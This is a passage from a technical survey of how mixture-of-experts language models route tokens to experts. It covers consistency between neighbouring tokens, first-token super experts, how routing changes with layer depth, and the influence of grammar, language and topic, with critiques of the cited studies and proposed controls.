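Mixtral's consistency is only slightly above chance, although its raw score is close to OLMoE's. Much of the repetition that Jiang and colleagues found between neighbouring tokens probably fades within 16 tokens. Most of the 20 models had similar scores on four-token segments and diverged on longer ones, so consistency is common over a phrase but rarer over a passage.

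The contrast between Qwen3 and OpenMoE bears on the dispute over context. Both select one expert in 16 and are about equally uneven in how often they use each expert, yet Qwen3 repeats experts between neighbouring tokens far more often than chance, and OpenMoE only slightly more often. This would be expected if OpenMoE's routing mostly follows the token, as Xue and colleagues claim, since the token changes at every step. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a router that responded to a fast-changing aspect of context, such as a word's grammatical role, would also show little repetition. The contrast could also come from OpenMoE's shared expert or from its having far fewer MoE layers than Qwen3.

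To find out what affects consistency, Liang and colleagues trained small OLMoE-based models, each with 1.43 billion parameters, changing one design choice at a time. The standard version scored 43.6%. Removing load balancing raised the score to 56.4%, partly because the router then used some experts nearly all the time. Stronger balancing lowered it to 36.4%. Adding one shared expert gave 41.4%, and adding two gave 38.8%. Selecting more experts per token also raised the score. They attribute this to the larger number of possible combinations, but the score expected by chance also rises.

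Load balancing and local consistency can coexist if the load is balanced across many texts rather than within each one. Qwen3 comes close to this. A single text uses some experts heavily, but those experts differ between subjects, so the overall load stays fairly even.

### Why neighbouring tokens share experts

A linear router gives similar scores to similar hidden states, so neighbouring tokens share experts when their hidden states are similar in the directions that affect the router's scores. This similarity could have several causes.

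Neighbouring tokens may belong to the same word or be identical. In text samples from Mixtral, Jiang and colleagues noticed that the pieces of a word, such as "self" in Python or "Question" in English, often went to the same first-choice expert. Indentation tokens in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. A router that didn't use context could produce the indentation pattern, because the tokens repeat. Repeated tokens can't explain much of Mixtral's overall repetition of experts, however, since repetition in the first layer is close to chance even on code.

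Shared subject matter may better explain repetition over longer stretches. Liang and colleagues compared each expert's consistency with its specialisation. In many models, including Qwen3 and OLMoE, experts that were used more in some kinds of text than in others also tended to be more consistent. Specialisation in particular input tokens had a negative or insignificant correlation with consistency in most models. These are correlations across experts, so they don't separate the effect of subject matter from that of other things that persist through a text, such as its language or formatting.

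Position probably contributes little. Neighbouring tokens have nearly identical positions, so they would often share experts in Mixtral's first layer if position had a strong influence there, but they don't. Liang and colleagues also found almost the same consistency at every position except the very start of a text. This is weaker evidence, because a router could favour different experts at different positions and still repeat its choices equally often at each.

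A direct test could separate these causes by comparing three kinds of token pairs. Tokens at neighbouring positions in unrelated texts share little except position, so any overlap in their experts beyond what uneven expert use produces would be due to position. Distant tokens in the same text share its subject and language. Neighbouring tokens in the same text share position, subject, language and the immediate phrase, so their additional overlap would measure the effect of the phrase.

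### The first token

The first token in a text can attend only to itself, so its hidden state contains no information from other tokens, and some routers treat it very differently from later tokens. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that the router in Qwen3-30B-A3B gives a few experts in early layers exceptionally large scores for the first token, while scores for ordinary tokens are spread more evenly. The pattern is the same for every dataset tested, including mathematics, code and Chinese exam questions.

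The model has three of these "super experts", numbered 68, 92 and 82, which sit in layers 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Their outputs contain extreme values, which the layers add to the residual stream, so the first token's massive activations build up over the three layers. Later tokens then attend heavily to the first token. In these early layers, the unusual routing therefore comes before the massive activations and helps create them. In later layers, the activations already dominate the hidden state that the router receives, so the first token's scores differ from those of other tokens there too.

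The researchers confirmed the role of these experts by making the model skip them whenever the router selected them. The massive activations disappeared, and other tokens' attention to the first token fell by about 90%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.7 to 59.9, whereas skipping three randomly chosen experts out of the model's 6,144 left perplexity at 8.7. Mixtral has one super expert and DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two, also in early layers.

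The first token is the clearest case of routing that depends on position, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the text. Even for the first token, the effect of position can be hard to separate from that of token identity, because some models begin every text with the same special token. Putting different ordinary words first, then moving the same words further into the text, would show whether the router responds to position or identity.

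## How routing changes from early to late layers

The hidden state that a router receives contains everything the model has computed for a token so far. In a model with ordinary residual connections, the residual stream that reaches the router in layer L is, before normalisation, the sum

x = e + Σ aₘ + Σ fₘ

Here e is the token's embedding, aₘ is the attention output of layer m (for m ≤ L), and fₘ is the output of the experts in layer m (for m < L). Because the router is linear, each expert's score is a sum of contributions from these terms, apart from the rescaling that normalisation applies. The balance between these contributions changes with depth.

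### From token to context to prediction

In the first layers, few layer outputs have been added to the token's embedding, so the embedding usually makes up much of the hidden state. A linear router can then separate tokens whose embeddings differ along the directions that affect its scores, but it has to give similar scores to tokens with similar embeddings. Context can change which experts are selected only through the few attention outputs added so far.

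By the middle layers, the token's embedding is one of many contributions to the router's input. Two occurrences of a token go to different experts if their contexts shift the router's scores by more than the routing margin. Different tokens in similar contexts can go to the same experts because earlier layers have added many of the same terms to both.

Near the end, the model has to turn the state into a prediction of the next token. It does this with another linear map, so tokens with the same likely continuation tend to have similar states, and a linear router tends to treat them alike. This fits Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that routing in OLMoE's later layers follows the predicted token more closely than the current one. Wang and colleagues likewise expect early states to reflect the input tokens and late states to reflect the anticipated output. They draw on research on dense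 models, including work by Vedang Lad and colleagues, who divide a model's processing into four stages, from assembling words out of tokens to sharpening the final prediction.

Hayashi and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements by layer, using C programs written by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity between the experts selected at corresponding positions in programs that compiled to different instructions. Random selection would give 0.016. The last column is the similarity when the tokens are the same minus the similarity when they differ.

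| Layer (0–39) | Same token | Different tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.709 | 0.101 | 0.608 |
| 4 | 0.513 | 0.103 | 0.410 |
| 8 | 0.495 | 0.190 | 0.305 |
| 14 | 0.485 | 0.223 | 0.262 |
| 20 | 0.437 | 0.194 | 0.243 |
| 26 | 0.433 | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| 34 | 0.483 | 0.156 | 0.327 |
| 38 | 0.401 | 0.118 | 0.283 |

Positions with the same token share more experts at every layer, so the two columns never cross. Token identity, or something that accompanies it, therefore still matters in the middle of the network. Hayashi and colleagues nevertheless call the result a crossing pattern, in which token identity dominates at the input and context dominates in the middle.

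The difference between the columns is the better guide to the token's influence, because it largely removes the effect of experts that the router selects almost everywhere. This difference falls by 60% between the first layer and layer 20, then rises slightly. It probably still overstates the token's influence, because positions with matching tokens are also likely to have more similar text just before them.

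The model uses full attention in ten of its 40 layers and linear attention, which needs less compute, in the other 30. Hayashi and colleagues found no significant difference in routing similarity between the two kinds of layer, so depth seems to matter more than the type of attention that precedes the router.

*LayerScope* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division while trying to predict which experts a server should load in advance. In DeepSeek and Moonlight models, a predictor based on tokens and earlier expert choices worked better near the input and output than in the middle, while one based on the preceding layer's hidden state worked best in the middle layers. Because the first predictor also used earlier expert choices, its success can't be credited to token identity alone.

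Nuriyev and Kulp found that in gpt-oss-20b, the expert selections in layers 1 to 7 have high mutual information with one another, while those around layer 11 share little information with either early or late layers. Token identity could explain what the early selections share, though Nuriyev and Kulp didn't test this. Both models in *DeepSeek-V4* choose experts from the token ID alone in their first three layers, which also fits the view that early routing needs little context.

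### Language, token identity and position in the two parts

Ye and colleagues make the much stronger claim that routing in the middle layers bypasses the token's language, identity and position. They ran about two million tokens of web text through six models, split each hidden state into router-visible and router-blind parts, and trained probes to predict the three properties from each part. They scored the probes by normalised mutual information so that they could compare properties with different numbers of possible values.

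In every model and at every layer, information about all three properties was mainly in the router-blind part. The gap between the blind and visible parts was widest in the middle layers, where the visible part contained very little of this information, and narrowed at the first and last layers. Ye and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found only weak correlations between routing and such properties because the router "is not reading them".

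This conclusion is doubtful because the two parts differ greatly in size. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the visible part has at most 128 directions and the blind part has at least 1,920. In gpt-oss-20b, the figures are 32 and 2,848. A probe of the blind part has many more directions to use, so it would probably do better even if the router's directions had nothing to do with language.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that the average states of two equally common languages are a distance δ apart, and that states vary around these averages with standard deviation σ in every direction. The best classifier mislabels a fraction Φ(−δ/2σ) of tokens, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A random subspace with r of the D directions retains, on average, r/D of the squared distance between the languages, so the distance shrinks to about

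δ√(r/D)

If δ is 8σ, a classifier that uses the blind part of Qwen3-30B-A3B mislabels fewer than one token in 10,000. A classifier that uses 128 random directions in the same model mislabels 16% of tokens, and one that uses 32 random directions in gpt-oss-20b mislabels 34%. A router whose directions were random with respect to language would therefore produce the same kind of gap that Ye and colleagues found.

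The visible part has about the same number of directions in every layer, so its size alone doesn't explain why the gap changes with depth. The contents of the state also change. Token identity accounts for so much of the state in the first layer that even random directions would capture a good deal of it. The gap could be narrower there because of what the state contains rather than which directions the router uses.

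A fair comparison would measure the visible part against a random subspace of the same size at each layer. Ye and colleagues report no such control. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) uses one in OLMoE, though to study whether a text was in the training data. If the visible part contained less information about language than random subspaces of the same size, that would be good evidence that routers avoid that information.

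The small part of the residual stream that the router sees can hold a lot of information about some properties. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) trained probes to identify what a model was doing at each point as it solved mathematics problems, using labels for nearly 79,000 segments of text. Probes on the full 2,048-dimensional residual stream scored 0.658 at the best layer. Probes on the 128 routing logits of a single layer scored about five points lower, and those on the logits of nine neighbouring layers together scored 0.659. So a small visible part doesn't have to produce low figures like those for language, token identity and position, though the model may spread some properties more widely over the state than others.

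Better evidence exists for language, and it doesn't depend on the size of the two parts. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, found that routers generally choose more similar experts for translations of the same text in the middle layers than in the first and last ones, as one would expect if language had less influence on routing in the middle.

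The claim is harder to sustain for token identity. Ye and colleagues probed only the 100 most common token IDs, and the results may differ for rarer tokens. Nuriyev and Kulp's decoder recovered 63.1% of tokens from their expert selections, which would be impossible if routing discarded token identity throughout the network. But that decoder used all 24 layers, including the early and late ones where Ye and colleagues agree that token identity is visible. Nuriyev and Kulp didn't measure accuracy with fewer layers. Training the same decoder on only the middle layers would test the claim directly.

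Even a faint trace of the token in the visible part could change the selected experts if the router responds strongly to the trace's direction or if the routing margin is small.

### How the routing signal changes between layers

Ye and colleagues also used probes to study how the information behind one layer's choice of expert relates to the next layer's. The probes predicted the highest-scoring expert at the current layer and the next. Their approximate accuracies across the six models were as follows.

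| Part of the hidden state | Current layer's expert | Next layer's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible | 99% | 35% |
| Router-blind | 67% | 65–75% |

The 99% figure is a check that the split works, since the visible part determines the scores and a linear probe can reproduce the router's calculation. More interestingly, the part with no effect on the current choice predicts the next one better than the visible part does. Ye and colleagues describe the visible part as a control signal that "rotates" from layer to layer while the rest of the state accumulates information.

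For example, the toy router introduced earlier responds only to the first two coordinates of the state (3, 1, 5, 0). Suppose the next layer's router responds only to the third. Then the 5 has no effect on the first router's choice but completely determines the second's, even if the state doesn't change between the layers. The second router's signal is new because it comes from different directions, though no component had to write it between the layers.

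Ye and colleagues propose that each layer's experts transform the blind part of the hidden state to prepare the next layer's signal. Their probe results limit how much the experts can be adding to that signal. The probes use the hidden state as it enters the current layer's experts, and they can already predict the next layer's choice 65 to 75% of the time. Part of that accuracy could come from predicting the experts' output, which depends on the same state.

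A more direct test predicts the next layer's experts by applying that layer's router to the current hidden state, with no additional training. Engineers have used this method for years to load experts early. *Fast Inference of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Offloading* (2023) reported that the predictions are accurate, and *Prefetch-Steered Routing* (2026) explains that this is because the residual stream changes little between consecutive layers. When a prediction is right, the stream already contained the information that determines the next choice, in directions the next router can use.

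The accuracy of predicting experts one layer ahead varies widely with depth. *Who Should Own the Expert Cache?* (2026) describes a system in which such predictions correctly identified 64.7% of the selected experts overall, but between 1% and 84% in individual layers. *Accelerating Mixture-of-Expert Inference with Adaptive Expert Split Mechanism* (2025) found that states differ more between the first few layers and that predictions there are poor. Yu and colleagues found that this method works especially well in the middle layers. Early layers therefore seem to add much of the information that the next router uses, while in the middle layers most of that information is already present.

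The visible part predicts the next expert with 35% accuracy, far above the 1 to 3% that random guessing would achieve with evenly used experts, although Ye and colleagues say it contains "almost no information" about that expert. The blind part has 15 to 89 times as many directions as the visible part in these models, which must account for some of its advantage.

They support the idea of rotation with another measurement, the cosine similarity between each part of the state at one layer and the same part at the next. For the blind part it settles between 0.75 and 0.90, and for the visible part it is much lower. But a large contrast would appear even if the state stayed exactly the same. If two routers had random row spaces of r directions each, the expected similarities for an unchanged state would be about

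visible: r/D

blind: 1 − r/D

With the dimensions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, these values are 0.06 and 0.94. Real routers aren't random, so their values will differ, but the contrast mainly shows that neighbouring routers use different directions and gives little evidence about whether the model rewrites the information.

Labzin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using subspaces of equal size. They used R² to measure how well the state at one layer predicts the state at the next, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average. In four models, R² was between 0.37 and 0.54 for the directions that affect routing, and between 0.79 and 0.86 for the same number of directions in which the state varies most. The routing signal therefore changes faster between layers than the most prominent contents of the state. In OLMoE, where R² was 0.50, about half of the routing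 signal's variation is still predictable from the previous layer.

### Late layers during prefill

Attention repeatedly mixes information between tokens, which can make their states more alike with depth, as happens in gpt-oss-20b but not in Trinity Mini. To measure this, Wang and colleagues stacked the hidden states of a text into a matrix and computed how much of the total squared length lay along its strongest direction:

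σ₁² / Σ σⱼ²

where the σⱼ are the matrix's singular values. A value near 1 means that all the tokens point in nearly the same direction or its opposite.

Token states also became more alike with depth in the dense models tested, except for Gemma 3, which has extra normalisation steps. The effect is therefore common and doesn't depend on having experts. Trinity Mini differs, but its optimiser, Muon, may not be the reason. Wang and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture, one trained with AdamW and the other with Muon, and found similar distributions of cosine similarity between tokens at the layer they examined.

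More surprisingly, routing can also converge for unrelated texts. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a difficult 411-token exam question and a 2,500-token passage about the history of Wimbledon. During prefill, when the model processes the prompt before generating anything, it used nearly the same experts for both texts in the later layers. As the model wrote its answer to the question, its expert use diverged from that for the Wimbledon passage, and it diverged sooner in later layers.

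This doesn't contradict their finding that gpt-oss-20b's router scores stop becoming more alike after layer 11. That measurement compares tokens within one text, while this one compares the overall use of experts in two texts. Tokens can go to many different experts within each text even when both texts use the experts in the same proportions.

To see how widespread the convergence is, Wang and colleagues deleted 20 of the 32 experts in each of the last few layers, keeping the 12 that the model used most on a single handwritten paragraph. They measured the change in negative log-likelihood, which rises when a model predicts text less well. Removing experts from the last two layers raised it by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics. The increase was much larger when the text also included a completion, whether or not gpt-oss-20b had written it.

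The deleted experts are therefore important for generating text, even though the model hardly uses them when processing prompts. Researchers who record routing only on prompts could wrongly conclude that these experts are redundant, or that late routing doesn't respond to content.

The result for prompts is harder to interpret. Prompts on all topics may need the same 12 experts, or the choice of experts in the last two layers may hardly matter when the model is only processing a prompt. Repeating the test with 12 randomly chosen experts would distinguish between these explanations. If the loss again rose by less than 10%, the original result would not be evidence of convergence. The second explanation is somewhat plausible, because the last layer's output for a prompt token affects the answer only if that token is the last in the prompt.

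Wang and colleagues suspect that the convergence occurs because gpt-oss-20b begins its answers the same way whatever the prompt, with a marker that opens its reasoning and then a phrase such as "We need to". If late-layer states reflect the upcoming output, different prompts should lead to similar states. In support of this, they found no comparable convergence in ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, an instruction-tuned model that doesn't reason before answering. They also found that removing the chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and the model's turns, reduced the convergence in gpt-oss-20b.

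This explanation doesn't fully account for why the convergence covers hundreds of earlier tokens, since the model needs to predict the start of its answer only at the end of the prompt. The explanation would work if the model already predicted the start of its answer at those earlier positions, which researchers could check by decoding its prediction at each one.

Repeating the input can produce convergence in models that don't otherwise show it. When Wang and colleagues repeated texts from different domains up to 12 times each, the similarity in expert use between domains rose with the number of copies, towards the level found within a single domain. In ERNIE-4.5, token states also became more alike, which supports their view that repetition strengthens a direction shared by all the tokens until it dominates the routing.

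Late states may also converge because the model is performing the same operation on every text. Once a text has repeated several times, the model can predict the next token by copying, whatever the subject. Repetition did make the models' outputs more predictable, which is consistent with this explanation, but different inputs still led to different outputs. The convergence in gpt-oss-20b occurs without repetition, so it may have a different cause.

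### Differences between models

Two kinds of entropy describe how routing varies with depth, and they measure different things. The entropy of the router's probabilities for a single token is low when the router strongly prefers a few experts. The entropy of overall expert use is high when tokens are spread evenly over the experts. A router can strongly prefer one expert for each token and still use all of them equally. If the router drew one expert at random from its probabilities p, the choice would carry

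I = H(p̄) − average of H(p)

bits of information about the input, where p̄ is the average of p over all tokens. Lower entropy for individual tokens therefore makes routing more informative only if overall use stays varied.

Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing entropy for individual tokens falls with depth in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE and gpt-oss-20b, and falls faster for text in languages other than English. This may help explain why vocabulary specialisation rises with depth in OLMoE, while the same token's experts become less consistent with depth in Qwen3.5. When entropy is lower, the gaps between expert scores tend to be larger, so a change of context is less likely to replace the top-scoring expert. The studies behind the OLMoE and Qwen3.5 specialisation and consistency results also used different measures and very different texts.

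Phi-3.5-MoE is an exception to the usual account of early layers. Its first layer sends text in every language to the same few experts. Bandarkar and colleagues could not explain this, but they suggest poor load balancing as a possible cause. The choice of experts in that layer therefore carries little information about the token, even though the hidden state is closest to the embedding there.

In Ternovtsii and Bilak's small model, which has 1,024 experts in each of eight layers, entropy rises with depth instead of falling. The router's highest probability for any expert averages 0.29 in the first layer and 0.09 in the last. Entropy in the last layer is 4.92 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about 137 experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak interpret this as coarse sorting by meaning in early layers and broader combinations of experts in later ones. The model is small and its router is unusual,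 so the results are weak evidence about larger models, but they show that routing probabilities don't have to become more concentrated with depth.

Architecture may also affect routing. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found that the entropy of overall expert use was higher in the base version of Nemotron-3-Nano than in that of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and varied more from layer to layer. Nemotron has attention layers and Mamba-2 layers between its 23 MoE layers, and the paper suggests that these interruptions make routing more erratic. Mamba-2 layers carry context forward in a running summary. Qwen3.5 also mixes two ways of handling context, but Hayashi and colleagues found no corresponding difference in its routing. However, every layer of Qwen3.5 contains experts, so it has no such interruptions.

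## Grammatical category, language, topic and task in routing patterns

The experts chosen for a token depend on its context. Researchers have looked for four properties of that context in routing patterns: the word's grammatical category, and the text's language, topic, and task or overall meaning. All four correlate with vocabulary, so routing patterns would vary with them even if the router used only token IDs.

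### How vocabulary can imitate topic

A classifier can identify a text's topic very accurately even from routing that ignores context. Suppose a router always sends certain words to expert 1, and these words make up 12% of medical text and 10% of legal text. The best possible guess of the topic from one token's routing is right only 51% of the time. In a text of 1,000 tokens, however, expert 1 processes about 120 tokens if the text is medical and about 100 if it is legal. If the tokens are independent, guessing the topic from this count is right about 84% of the time, and with 4,000 tokens about 98% of the time. Real models have dozens of experts in each of many layers, so much shorter texts may be enough.

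To separate the two explanations, a researcher can split the difference between topics into two parts. Let q_a(t) be the share of tokens in topic a that have ID t, and let p_a(t) be the share of those tokens that go to a given expert. The expert's share of topic a is the sum of q_a(t)p_a(t) over all tokens. The difference between its shares of topics a and b is exactly

Σ [q_a(t) − q_b(t)] · p̄(t) + Σ q̄(t) · [p_a(t) − p_b(t)]

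where p̄ and q̄ are averages over the two topics. The sum on the left is the effect of vocabulary. The sum on the right is the effect of context, and it is zero if the expert receives the same share of each token in both topics.

For example, suppose "cell" makes up 20% of the tokens in a biology corpus and 5% in a legal one, and all the other tokens are "the". An expert receives 10% of the occurrences of "the" in both corpora, but 90% of the occurrences of "cell" in biology and 50% in law. It therefore receives 26% of all tokens in biology and 12% in law. Vocabulary accounts for 9 points of the 14-point difference, and context for 5. The method works only for tokens that occur in both topics, and the context part can include influences other than topic, such as the preceding word.

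A similar control works for classifiers. The researcher replaces the routing of each token with the routing of the same token in a randomly chosen text, then classifies the texts again. This keeps each text's vocabulary but removes the influence of its context, so any remaining accuracy comes from vocabulary.

### Grammatical category

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, ran 5,000 English sentences through six models. The sentences came from OntoNotes, a corpus that labels each word with its part of speech, such as noun, verb or punctuation. For each part of speech in each layer, they found the k experts that processed the most tokens of that kind, where k is the number of experts the router selects per token, and measured what share of the processing those experts did. They also trained a small neural network to predict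 a token's part of speech from its expert path.

| Model | Selected / routed experts | Share processed by a category's top k experts | Share expected with even routing | Accuracy of predicting part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 / 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 86% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 / 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 / 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 6 / 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 80% |
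| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 / 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 82% |
| OLMoE | 8 / 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 75% |

In every model, the top experts for a part of speech processed at least twice the share expected with even routing. Preferences were strongest for punctuation and symbols. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, two of the 16 experts did 85% of the punctuation processing, while the highest figure for verbs was 62%. Even routing is a weak baseline, though, because some experts handle a large share of every kind of token. A better baseline would be the share of all tokens that the k most used experts process.

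Antoine and colleagues also report that predicting the most common part of speech for each word form, without any routing or context, is right 91% of the time. This is better than the predictions from routing in all six models. A router that used only the token ID could therefore produce paths that predict part of speech as well as the observed paths do. They point out that their network was not given the word itself and conclude that routers capture syntactic information, but a path that identifies the word also reveals its usual part of speech.

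Splitting the data by token makes this explanation more likely, because the same word could appear in both the training and test sets, and the network could learn the typical path of "the" or "said" and the label that goes with it. In DBRX, DeepSeekMoE and Phi-3.5-MoE, withholding the first layers' routing reduced accuracy more than withholding the last layers' did. We would also expect this if token identity were responsible, since it has the most influence on early routing.

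The accuracies may still underestimate how much information the paths contain. The input for Mixtral had 64 entries, one for each of the two experts selected in each of 32 layers, so the network apparently received expert numbers as ordinary quantities. That would make expert 5 more similar to expert 6 than to expert 50, although the numbering is arbitrary. The problem would be worse in models with many experts, and might partly explain OLMoE's low score.

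Words that can belong to several categories would provide a better test. "Record" is a noun in "a record" and a verb in "to record". If G is the part of speech, R the routing and T the token ID, the information that routing adds to the token is

I(G; R | T) = H(G | T) − H(G | T, R)

This quantity is zero if routing provides no information about grammar beyond what the token already provides. Since the word form alone is enough to identify the correct category for 91% of tokens, an average over all tokens mostly measures easy cases. The test should also use words whose category is clear from the preceding text, because the router cannot access later text.

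### Language

Translations are well suited to studying language because they preserve a text's meaning while replacing most of its tokens. Bandarkar and colleagues used FLORES-200, a collection of passages translated into many languages, to compare English with 12 other languages in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE and gpt-oss-20b. For each passage and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over all tokens. They then compared the English average P with the translation's average Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

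JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

where M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 if the two texts use the experts in the same proportions and 1 if they have no experts in common. Because routing entropy falls with depth, they adjusted the divergence to make layers comparable.

The divergence from English was high in the first and last layers and lower in between. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3. In OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, most languages didn't show it, but French and Chinese did.

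Vocabulary alone could explain the high divergence at both ends, because translations contain different tokens and lead to different predicted tokens, but it can't easily explain the agreement in the middle. This is especially true for languages with different scripts, which share few tokens besides numbers and punctuation. The middle routers could be responding to shared meaning or treating all text much the same. However, when Bandarkar and colleagues compared English texts, routing for mathematical and medical texts differed most from routing for general text in the middle layers, which is evidence against uniform treatment. These differences were smaller than those between languages. One could test whether meaning matters by checking if an English passage is routed more like its own translation than like the translation of an unrelated passage.

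Models also tended to understand a language better when they routed it more like English. Bandarkar and colleagues measured understanding with Belebele, a set of reading-comprehension questions about the same passages in each language. In OLMoE's middle layers, the correlation between divergence from English routing and accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95. In gpt-oss-20b it was weaker, between −0.40 and −0.60. For Bambara, which the models barely understood, divergence stayed high throughout. The amount of training text in each language could affect both routing and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't establish that different routing causes poor understanding.

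They tested for a causal effect by changing the routing. After finding experts that the router selected much more often for English mathematics problems than for general text, they raised these experts' scores in the middle layers, or forced the router to select them, while each model answered mathematics questions in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b. In gpt-oss-20b, accuracy rose by 9.6 points in Swahili but fell by 2.8 in Chinese. A similar experiment on medical questions raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Changes outside the middle layers made results worse.

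These gains support the idea that the models underuse helpful experts when working in languages other than English. English accuracy on the mathematics questions fell slightly in all three models, so the change didn't improve mathematics in general. But the experiment raised the scores of mathematics experts instead of making overall routing more like English. Bandarkar and colleagues also chose the selection threshold and the strength of the change separately for each model, which makes small gains less convincing unless they hold up on questions not used for tuning.

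Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, found the same pattern across layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but focused on experts used mainly for one language. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language made up more than a set share of the expert's use, with all languages weighted equally. English and Chinese had the most exclusive experts. Bengali and Swahili, which have little training text, had more than German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean and Arabic. The researchers inferred that the better-supported languages do well by sharing experts with English and Chinese.

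The choice of languages may have influenced this result. An expert used for German, Spanish and French text doesn't count as exclusive to any of them. Bengali and Swahili had no close relatives in the sample, so their experts were more likely to count as exclusive.

Chen, Cai and colleagues then prevented the router from selecting each language's exclusive experts. The table shows how this affected answers to mathematics questions, with averages over eight languages.

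| Layers where exclusive experts were blocked | Correct, average | Correct, Swahili | In the right language, average | In the right language, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 54.8% | 90.9% | 88.0% |
| Early | 73.1% | 6.8% | 92.0% | 89.6% |
| Middle | 83.6% | 48.0% | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| Late | 78.4% | 20.4% | 56.9% | 3.6% |

Blocking early experts made the model misread questions, particularly in Bengali and Swahili, while blocking late ones often made it answer in the wrong language. The difference was clearest in French. With its late French experts blocked, the model answered 88.0% of the French questions correctly, slightly more than before, but hardly ever in French. Blocking another language's experts had little effect, so the damage was specific to the language. The small effect in the middle layers is harder to interpret because those layers have fewer exclusive experts,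 so the experiment blocked fewer there. Blocking equal numbers of experts at each depth would be a fairer comparison.

The two studies differ on how much language relatedness matters. Bandarkar and colleagues found that related languages have more similar routing, but that this explains only a small part of the link between routing and performance. Chen, Cai and colleagues conclude that steering the middle layers towards experts associated with English or Chinese works best for languages close to the steering language. Their results don't support this well. Steering towards English raised average accuracy on another mathematics test from 80.8% to 82.7%, but German, a close relative of English, didn't improve, while the unrelated Swahili gained 7.2 points. Japanese gained 0.8 points from steering towards Chinese and nothing from steering towards English. All the scores are multiples of 0.8,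 which suggests 125 questions per language, so the gain for Japanese was probably a single question.

### Topic

Routing seems to depend on topic in OLMoE but not in Mixtral. Jiang and colleagues compared how Mixtral's first, middle and last layers distributed tokens from different parts of the Pile, a large collection of texts, among the experts. The distributions were very similar for physics and mathematics papers from arXiv, biomedical abstracts and philosophy papers. They differed slightly only for a set of synthetic mathematics problems, mainly in the first and last layers. Jiang and colleagues attribute this difference to the problems being synthetic and covering only a narrow range of language.

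OLMoE's developers found much stronger domain preferences in their own model than in Mixtral. They measured domain specialisation, the share of a domain's tokens routed to a given expert. With even routing, this would be 12.5% in OLMoE and 25% in Mixtral. In OLMoE's first layer, one expert processed nearly 100% of tokens from arXiv papers. In the middle of the network, tokens from arXiv papers and code often went to the same experts. Tokens from general web text were spread much more evenly, and in Mixtral every domain stayed close to 25%. Upcycling or Mixtral's smaller number of experts could explain both this difference and Mixtral's weaker vocabulary specialisation.

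Vocabulary explains part of OLMoE's pattern, such as the expert for units of measurement, but it doesn't easily explain the expert that processes nearly all arXiv tokens. That expert must receive nearly every comma and "the" in those papers. If the router used only the token ID, it would also send that expert nearly every comma and "the" in web text, along with the other common words found in both kinds of text. The expert's share of web text would then be far above 12.5%, but web text is spread more evenly across experts. Context therefore probably affects routing even in OLMoE's first layer. The contextual signal may be LaTeX, the markup language of many arXiv papers, in which case the router is responding to format more than to scientific content.

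Domain preferences also carry over to new texts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* first identified experts with an unusually large number of neurons important to one domain, such as medicine or code. In all six models tested, these experts received a larger share of routing on new text from their own domain than on new text from other domains. The difference ranged from 4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE to 26 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Vocabulary may account for some of this difference, because the paper's control for vocabulary measured neurons instead of routing.

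*Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) proposes that a domain expert should be active often in its domain and should prefer domain-specific tokens to common ones. These criteria are a reasonable description of an expert's job, but they can't show whether the router uses the topic of the surrounding text.

In *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) trained small models with four experts per layer and sent all the tokens of a sequence to the same experts, so the router could not choose a different expert for each word. The choice of experts varied weakly with the subject of exam questions, but not with language, even in a model trained on English, German, French and Italian. Assigning each of the four languages its own expert gave a perplexity of 11.72, slightly worse than the 11.61 of a learned router that chose once for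 the whole network. Routing by token worked much better than either, with a perplexity of 9.91. Dividing experts by language or topic is possible, but at this small scale it was less useful than dividing them more finely.

### A core of experts for every domain

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that most routing depends little on domain. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains such as physics, law and the humanities. They recorded how OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B routed the last token of each question. For each domain and layer, they ranked the experts by average routing weight and kept the top k.

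These top experts were nearly the same in every domain. The average Jaccard similarity between two domains was about 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, two domains shared between seven and eight of their top eight experts on average. Two random sets of eight would have a similarity of 0.07. The lowest similarity in any layer was 0.53, in Qwen3.

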